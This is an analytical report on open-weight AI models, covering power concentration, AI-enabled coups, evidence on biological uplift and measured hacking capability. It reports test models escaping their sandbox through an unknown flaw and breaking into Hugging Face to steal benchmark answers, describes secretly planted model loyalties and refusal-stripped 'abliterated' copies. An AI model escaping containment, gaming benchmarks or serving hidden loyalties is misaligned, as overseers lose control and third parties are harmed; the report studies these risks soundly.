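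He overstates this a little. People adapt open models all the time, and a small company can make one much better at its own task. But they can't repeat the training that produced the model, or do the larger training run that will produce its successor. Alexander finds this reassuring for safety, but it makes open weights less useful for preventing concentration of power, because the few organisations that can train the next model still decide what everyone else gets to download.

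David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West develop the objection furthest, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They examine the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build AI. Openness can let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend some of these, but it leaves the scarcest ones with the companies that already have them. They argue that openness can even strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free frameworks for building AI. When outsiders build with these frameworks, Meta and Google can easily take in the resulting work and hire people who already know the tools. Large companies have also used talk of openness to argue for lighter regulation.

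The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion before large language models existed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, so influence over AI would more closely match existing wealth and political power. He did not think this was necessarily bad. Computing power is spread fairly widely across countries, and governments can control it to some extent, so someone might prefer that it decide the outcome than that a single laboratory win through a secret breakthrough.

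Open weights may take power from model developers and hand some of it to chip makers and cloud companies. Whether this leaves power less concentrated depends on how much those companies compete, and funding the release of more models does nothing to increase that competition. The paper in *Nature* shows that open weights are not enough to disperse control over AI, but the falling prices among hosts are evidence that they do some good.

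### Smaller countries gain a model and come to rely on Chinese developers

Open weights most obviously benefit countries with no frontier developer. Nobody can refuse their governments a copy of K3's weights, and their companies can build on them without permission from Washington or Beijing. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that fear of centralised AI isn't just a libertarian concern, because governments fear each other too. He said people might accept their own government controlling the world's AI, but would feel differently about a major government chosen at random.

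The best open-weight models are Chinese, however, so using them to avoid dependence on American companies creates dependence on Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 70% of the new models that developers made from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026, according to ATOM Project data cited by Technically. The share built on Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to 10% over the same period. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found that some organisations won't use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. That leaves them with weaker open-weight models.

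Relying on a Chinese open model is still less risky than relying on a foreign closed service, at least for access. Alibaba can't withdraw the copies of Qwen that people already have, but it can stop publishing new versions. It already kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, closed. Meta once led in open weights, but the data behind Epoch AI's index list its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's service. If all Chinese developers closed their new models, their users would keep the models they had but gradually fall behind. They could switch to Ergo, which on Raschka's figures would initially set them back about three months in capability.

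The supply of good open models may also depend on closed ones. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude explains some of K3's ability, though far from all of it. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese developers could no longer distill from them, and the lag could grow.

None of this does much to prevent one state from dominating others. A published model gives every country the same software, but a country with a million advanced chips can run far more copies of it than a country with a thousand, and can use them for weapons, intelligence and further AI research all at once. A state could also keep a better model secret. Open weights raise the minimum capability available to weaker countries, which may help their economies and defences, but how far they trail the strongest country depends much more on who has the chips.

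### A small group could act before open models catch up

Coups have always depended on soldiers following orders and officials keeping the government running, so enough of them can defeat a coup by refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs, and they describe three ways this could happen. A leader might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only that leader. Insiders at a developer might build secret loyalties into models that others go on to use. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

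Open weights mainly help against exclusive access. They do almost nothing about an obedient robot army, which follows its commander whatever models citizens have downloaded. Their effect on secret loyalties is uncertain. Outsiders can examine a published model more thoroughly than a closed one, but a well-hidden loyalty is difficult to find. Someone could also plant a loyalty in a popular open model and let the model's users spread it.

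Bostrom gives the main theoretical reason to expect openness to help. If developers share code and findings, the race is closer, and one developer is less likely to get far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he also describes a case where the effect reverses, in which the world already has plenty of computing power and lacks only one last insight. Closed development strongly favours large groups, because each group has to make all the discoveries itself. With open development, everyone starts from the same shared knowledge, and even a tiny group might add the final piece.

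Suppose one large laboratory competes with ten small ones, each a tenth of its size. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to its size, the small groups have a combined chance of 50%. If the chance rises with the square of size, as it might when every group works alone, their combined chance is only about 9%. Openness that shifted the race from the second case to the first would make a small, unaccountable group much more likely to win. Today's dependence on huge training runs makes that outcome look less likely than it did in 2017. Bostrom was also writing about openness in code and research. Weights reveal less about how to build the next model, so releasing them alone should have weaker effects in both directions.

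Buterin doubts that a world where many AIs keep each other in check would be stable. He can see why people want an AI for every country, company and person, because nobody could then easily take over. He thinks this is healthier than one central AI by the standards of any political theory drawn from history. But if every AI improves exponentially, a leader that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If better AI also speeds up AI research, growth is faster than exponential and the leader pulls away.

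A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose each developer's growth rate is proportional to its current capability. The follower starts out growing at 50% a year, and the leader starts 10% ahead, a lead of about two months. The follower continues to reach each level about two months after the leader, but each month comes to contain much more progress, so after eighteen months the leader is 57% ahead. The fairly steady lag that Epoch AI measured is therefore no evidence against Buterin's worry. Mowshowitz made the same point when he wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models, "but the months are denser now".

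Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that multiplies effective computing power a hundredfold. A laboratory that found one could immediately use it to find the next improvement. An open model four months behind would then be of little use, and if the laboratory kept its discovery secret, the rest of the world might not know it had fallen behind.

However, AI research needs experiments that require chips, so progress may speed up more gradually than in the arithmetic above. Power also depends on more than who has the most capable model. A group trying to take over a country would face an army, courts and millions of citizens, and a slightly older AI could help these opponents notice the plot, secure their networks and organise. Open models may be most valuable here. Plotters inside a government or a dominant AI company could cut their opponents off from closed models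 when they needed them most, but not from open models already running on the opponents' own machines.

But open weights could also help plotters who have no special access. Once anyone can download a model that is very good at hacking, a small group needs fewer skilled accomplices to disrupt communications or power supplies on the day of a coup. Bostrom adds that a close race could make everyone less safe, because a leading developer that needs six more months to make a system safe may have to give up its lead to take that time. Open models are currently less than six months behind on most public tests.

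### Open weights work best against ordinary dependence

Open weights help limit market power, though less than the price comparisons suggest. Hosts charge less than developers, and customers can switch hosts while keeping the same model. There isn't yet good evidence that this has forced OpenAI or Anthropic to charge less for their best models, and both companies have kept growing.

The case for open weights is strongest when the concern is a supplier's power to cut off users' access. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever suppliers decide, but it fully protects only users with the hardware to run a model good enough for their needs. Everyone else has to rely on a company to host the model, but they can choose between hosts, which is still better than depending on a single supplier.

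Open weights have a mixed effect on whether one state can dominate others. They give smaller countries capable models that no foreign government can recall, but those countries depend on a handful of mostly Chinese developers for new ones. Open weights probably do little to stop a state with far more chips or a better secret model.

Open weights are least reliable as a safeguard against a seizure of power. They could make a takeover harder if AI progress stays gradual and the people resisting it have their own hardware. If AI starts to speed up its own development, or the developer never releases the decisive model, open weights would probably come too late. Nobody has measured any of this, so these claims rest on theory and guesses about the speed of progress.

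For funders whose main fear is a takeover, the difficulty is that open models would have to stay very close to the frontier to help prevent one, and a release there is also most likely to give attackers capabilities they don't already have. But a model that is many months old and fits on one server may be good enough to protect a clinic or a small business from its supplier.

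## How much do open models add to biological risk?

A pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than an attacker could reach directly, so biological weapons are the misuse that most worries people who oppose publishing frontier weights. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can run a trial in which volunteers build a weapon. Researchers instead test models on biology questions, measure how often models refuse to answer, and check whether people with a model do better at harmless laboratory work than people without one. Only the laboratory studies come close to measuring uplift, although people often quote test scores and refusal rates as if they did too.

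### An attacker can fail in ways that a model does little to change

An attacker has to want mass casualties, know how to cause them, have the hands-on skill, obtain materials and equipment, and release the agent effectively. Failing at any one of these stops the attack. If someone who already has the intent had a 10% chance of getting past each of the other four obstacles, their chance of getting past all four would be 1 in 10,000. A model that supplied all the necessary knowledge would raise that tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. For a laboratory worker from another field who already has the hands-on skill, the same model would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

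These numbers are invented, and real obstacles aren't independent of each other. But the example shows how an attack can remain very unlikely even when a model helps a lot with one step, and why helping skilled people may add more risk than helping beginners.

Models help most with knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the relevant information is already online, but a model lets a novice find it faster and apply it to a particular problem. A model can also pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally learn in the lab. It can't supply regulated materials, and some experts think most novices still couldn't get the materials and equipment or carry out the difficult procedures.

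A model doesn't make anyone want to kill, but more people may attempt an attack if it looks easier. The accounts that Anthropic banned for biological misuse are only weak evidence that anyone wanted to kill. CBS News reported use of Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", a broad description that may include legitimate research.

### Models outscore virologists on written tests

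The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of 322 questions, focuses on fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In April 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, gave it to an early version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

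The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The gap was already small a year earlier. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case test by retraining the model to be as capable in biology as possible, as a determined attacker might. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.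 OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that the release could add some biological capability.

The scores support that decision, because attackers could already download models that were about as good. They also suggest that keeping o3's weights private was not providing much protection. But if every developer compares its model only with those already available, each release can look like it adds almost no risk while the total risk keeps growing.

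A high score shows that the model has the information, but not that a beginner could get it out. Specialists wrote the questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

### Refusal rates mostly describe people who haven't altered the model

SaferAI also gave GLM-5.2 dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, and the model refused none of them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is slightly more reassuring. It found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions from a private set on sensitive biology than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models did.

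The two results may differ because the testers framed their requests differently. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused a practical task with no stated malicious purpose. Biology requests may work the same way, in which case an attacker could often get help by not mentioning the attack.

CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. It also tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, though an attacker would have no reason to keep them. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for copies without refusals, and found more than 8,000 models. A refusal rate therefore describes what a casual user will experience, and it is safer to assume that a determined attacker will face no refusals from any open model.

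Refusals give more protection in a closed model than in an open one, but they also block legitimate work. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tested models from ten developers in October and early November, using 542 biology prompts that experts had sorted by risk. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts at first and 57% in early November.

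*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how several models responded when a researcher asked about a method of preparing patient samples so that laboratories can detect infections by reading DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert colleague judged the reports from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model to be the best two, and the DeepSeek report cost five cents. One question is not enough to rank the models. But a scientist who works on detecting disease and keeps running into refusals has a good reason to want an open model, and any estimate of how openness affects biological risk should include the help it gives to defenders.

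### The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came much closer to measuring uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of work in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

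Participants worked alone, without protocols, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The assessors didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial is a reasonable guide to how much help an open model of the same ability would have given.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated the beginners' ability and, by a wider margin, how much the models would help.

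The participants with AI did make more progress along the way. Of these, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

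Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes no effect and a slight reduction in success, but it makes a tenfold improvement for beginners using those models very unlikely.

Some reasons for the weak result are specific to hands-on work. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong materials, and most participants had no way to notice. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would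 have helped.

The trial may have missed a real effect of AI. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. Participants also had just four hours of training in using the models, and more practised users might have got more out of them.

The 5% and 7% completion rates are also a poor guide to how many beginners could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask participants to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have none of that help, so the actual success rate should be much lower.

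### Nobody has tested newer models with trained people at the bench

The trial's participants used models released by August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Even with the three-month lag that Raschka found, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was roughly a year ahead of anything the participants had. That lag is for general ability, and biology skill may not have kept pace. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

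Models help beginners much more with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on written questions and coding exercises. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported effect of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about 3.5 times its original level. The only test without a gain asked for long written answers about virology, where the AI group scored 0.534 and the group without AI scored 0.582.

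Newer models have also given more help in trials of attack planning. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan biological attacks with and without AI, and neither found a significant benefit. Bengio and colleagues cite a later trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with planning tasks. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

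The Massachusetts trial gives some reassurance about novices but almost none about experts. No laboratory trial seems to have tested people who already have bench skills. They could notice when a model gets a sequence wrong, they know what to ask next, and they don't need YouTube to learn techniques. Bengio and colleagues describe an unsettled debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or lets novices do things they otherwise couldn't.

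The threat-actor taxonomy proposes that testers specify the attacker before they run a test, using six attributes such as prior knowledge, money and the time available. These attributes would also help people interpret existing results, because a finding about undergraduates with eight weeks does not transfer to a disgruntled scientist with two years, let alone to a state programme.

### Open design tools could make an attack worse as well as easier

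Biologists also use specialised models that are trained on DNA, protein or chemical data and can propose new molecules. Many of these tools are already open. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of the top tools. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard.

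Keeping language models closed would leave these tools available. Unlike a chatbot that explains known methods, they might change what an attacker could make. Researchers have used one to design a heavily altered virus from scratch, though it infects only bacteria. Some tools can propose pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. But many AI designs don't work, so a user still needs a laboratory and the skill to find out which ones do.

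A language model can run specialised tools for someone who doesn't know how to use them. An open-weight language model and an open design tool might each add little risk alone but considerably more together, and testing them separately would miss this. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much these combinations help people without training. This gap matters to anyone funding open models, because a general-purpose model they fund could let untrained people use tools that are already available.

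### A small attack might not give warning of a large one

Amodei treats biology differently because he thinks attack could be much faster than defence. In Anthropic's July post, he assumes that an attacker could work with widely available materials, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, to show how long defence takes even in the best case. A defender who finds a software flaw can sometimes send out a fix the same day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Giving defenders the attacker's model speeds up that work much less than it speeds up fixing software.

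Covid supports the argument's claim about defence, but the claim about attack assumes a model that may not exist yet. Beginners given a stocked laboratory and eight weeks mostly failed to make a harmless virus, and experts disagree with Amodei's premise that materials are easy to get. Pathogen detection and protective equipment can help against a new disease before there is a vaccine, but only if someone has paid for them in advance.

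Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with China taking part, rather than a ban on open models. His proposal depends on tests that can give a clear answer. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. Anthropic had this problem in February 2026, when it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Regulators would have to choose between requiring proof of safety, which might block every strong open model, and requiring only an absence of proven danger, which could lead them to approve a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

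Scott Alexander is less worried about acting too late. On Astral Codex Ten, he points out that most bioterrorists are bad at it and most of the classic agents don't scale. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. He argues that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An attack that would have killed one person would kill two, and the government would panic and ban open models before anything much worse happened.

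However, the median would still be zero if one attack on the list had killed a million people, and the fear is about such exceptional attacks. Alexander's gradual increase also fits poisons better than contagious diseases. A poison affects the people it reaches, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. But a small improvement to a contagious pathogen could make it keep spreading instead of dying out after a few cases, so the first AI-aided attack that anyone notices might be very large.

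Alexander himself raises another objection, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly. That increase takes about nine doublings. If, for illustration, AI's effect doubles every six months and there is one serious attempt every two years on average, the period lasts four and a half years and the chance of no attempt is about 10%. If the effect doubles every two months, the period shrinks to eighteen months and the chance of no attempt rises to 47%.

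He replies that AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At two attempts a year, the chance of no attempts in eighteen months falls to 5%. This helps his case considerably, but only if the early attempts succeed enough for people to notice them and investigators can tell that AI was involved. AI involvement is harder to detect when the attacker used an open model.

The ban Alexander expects could also stop only future releases, because models people have already downloaded can't be recalled. A warning attack would therefore be useful only if it happened while those models were still fairly weak, and nothing guarantees that it would come before the release of a dangerous one.

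His better argument is that hacking will alarm governments before biological misuse does. Criminals hack constantly, so there would be no long period without attempts, and the damage would be obvious. A government frightened by hacking might restrict open models in time to reduce the biological risk too, or it might only order companies to fix their software.

### Small attacks and a pandemic need separate estimates

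Nobody has measured the probability of an AI-aided biological attack. For beginners, the best evidence is the estimate that older models multiplied their chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.4. Multiplying a very small chance of an attack by about that much leaves it very small. Nobody has measured the multiplier for trained biologists using current open models, and they were more likely to succeed even without AI. Most of the uncertainty about the probability of an attack comes from this group.

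Open models account for only part of whatever biological risk AI adds, because attackers can sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models, though they risk being noticed. Even a good estimate of AI's total effect would therefore overstate how much open models contribute.

The scale of an attack depends mainly on whether the pathogen spreads between people and how quickly others respond. A language model that explains known methods probably affects the chance of success more than the number of deaths, but biological design tools could affect both.

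Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people, which averages out to 1,000 deaths a year. If open models doubled that chance, they would add another 1,000 deaths a year on average, even though the pandemic would still almost certainly not happen in any given year. Now suppose that a small poisoning happens once every two years and kills two people. Doubling the frequency of these poisonings would add one death a year on average.

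Alexander's record of failed attacks is useful evidence about the risk of poisonings, but very weak evidence about the risk of a pandemic. Ten years without a pandemic would be about 99.9% likely if the annual chance were 1 in 10,000, and still about 90% likely if it were 1 in 100.

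## How much do open models add to hacking, fraud and abuse imagery?

Researchers can test hacking much more directly than biological misuse, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. They can also compare the test results with plenty of real crime. A new frontier release probably matters most for hacking, since people can already commit fraud or make sexual abuse imagery with older models.

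### Open models are four to seven months behind at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking in mid-2026. The figure doesn't cover general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that needed some technical background to ones that needed about ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

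AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than its short tasks provide because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep working through a long task.

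Open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, they cost $15.17 and $6.12 per task respectively. Saving $39 per attempt by using GLM-5.2 instead of Claude won't matter much to a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars from one company, but it will matter to one who wants to try thousands of companies.

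AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of an attack test called The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes, so K3 was further behind the American models than the step counts suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

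K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the testers gave K3 a way into the network, built a path for it to find and had nobody defending. On a network with working alarms, the failed attempts would give defenders many chances to notice the attacker.

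K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break in. The testers gave it 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Another open model did better within weeks. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on the same set of Chrome flaws. It produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic had given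 Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it was so capable.

Tests that use well-known software can overstate how well a model would do on other software. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Remembered code would help less against a company's private software. In Irregular's simulated multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem probably affects absolute scores more than it affects how far open models lag behind closed ones.

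### Estimates of the lag depend on how hard the tests are

In September, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for the same model, using Epoch AI's index of hacking skill.

One likely reason is the mix of tests. Epoch AI built its index from about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models write exploits, according to its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Open models are weakest at this. On the Chrome benchmark, which also gives credit for partial progress, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On an easier benchmark called CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5. But Epoch AI thinks the best models are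 close to the highest possible score on CyberGym, so similar scores there are weak evidence of equal ability. An average that includes many easy tests makes the lag look shorter.

Another reason is that closed models improve in jumps. When Mythos Preview came out in April, it was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. An open model that scores slightly below it therefore counts as matching only the best closed model from before April, so its measured lag can be months longer than that of an open model that scores slightly higher.

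Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured tasks by how long they take human experts and estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by 5.7 months. It also found that the length of task the best models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures imply that open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. The best closed models managed tasks of roughly three hours when Lyptus tested them, so open models would have managed about an hour and a half.

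Open models may lag less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 in hacking but only one from December 2025 overall. Someone who used general benchmarks to decide whether a model was safe to publish could therefore underestimate how well it hacks.

### Hugging Face used an open model after closed ones refused

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that someone had broken into its servers. The intruder uploaded a dataset that ran malicious code, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Its AI monitoring had flagged the activity, and Hugging Face's staff wanted a language model to help them work through a log of more than 17,000 events.

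Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack log with leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked them because the log was full of attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log weren't sent to an outside provider.

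Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with some of their refusals turned off. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with code packages, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers.

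Willison (2026) considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The open model clearly helped, even though it was weaker than the models that had broken in, because reading a log is easier than planning an attack. But an approved account with a closed provider might have helped just as much. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work.

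Such programmes are most useful to organisations that join before they need help. A small company may have no security staff to apply, and a company in a country the provider distrusts may be refused. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own hardware before an attack. It also says it isn't arguing against safeguards on closed models.

The incident shows what attackers may soon be able to download, though it isn't an example of an open release arming an attacker, because closed models did the breaking in. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model should match GPT-5.6 Sol's July abilities between November 2026 and February 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from past lags whether open models would repeat the big jumps closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 then nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome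 exploits, so open developers have repeated at least part of one of those jumps.

### A few months' lag helps defenders only if they install the fixes

Maintainers and attackers can use the same model to find flaws in a program. If the maintainers find a flaw first, they can publish a fix and wait for users to install it. But publishing the fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new.

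A lag between the best closed models and open ones helps while defenders are searching for software flaws, as long as they can use the better models. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which Anthropic describes as a head start before attackers had comparable models. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

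The better model may not explain all of that increase. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Open models can also search for flaws, and Z.ai lists 2,436 found across 269 open-source projects.

Attackers can quickly exploit a flaw once maintainers publish a fix for it. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, and each exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours to build, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

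By October, researchers had done something similar with an open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, so even someone who installed every update the day it came out would have been exposed.

Real attackers have already exploited software flaws within a day of their disclosure. Digital Today reports that they exploited one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours, and one in another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours.

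Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January that no open model could find until June. The maintainers publish a fix in February, which reveals the flaw to attackers. A bank that installs the fix in March is exposed for a few weeks, but it is then safe three months before attackers could have found the flaw with an open model. A hospital that can't take its systems offline until September is exposed from February. If the defenders had never found the flaw, the hospital might have been safe until June.

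Slow patching is common, and Axios notes that most attacks use known flaws that organisations haven't yet fixed. IT staff often have to test an update to make sure it won't crash anything, and many updates require downtime. A lag of several months protects a browser that updates itself well, but it gives much less protection to a factory or hospital that updates once a year. Some old devices will never receive a fix, so for them a lag only postpones the danger.

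The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers have. That is true for finding flaws, but a better model can't make a hospital install updates faster. Uren argues in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should concentrate on tightening security because they can't keep dangerous models away from attackers. Better security would help no matter which model an attacker used. But trying to restrict models is less futile before they are published, since even a short delay gives defenders more time to fix their systems.

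Defenders may have an advantage in the long run, because one fix can protect every copy of a program while attackers have to keep finding new flaws. When the AI model Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used data-transfer program that developers had already checked unusually thoroughly, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If heavily checked software runs out of flaws that AI can find, releasing a strong model will become less dangerous over time. But curl is only one program, and most software gets much less attention.

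### Most documented AI crime involves closed models

Most documented cases of AI-assisted crime have so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In one example, OpenAI discovered and disrupted a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment scams, romance scams and impersonating the police. In another, Anthropic documented growing use of AI models to write malware and steal passwords and data.

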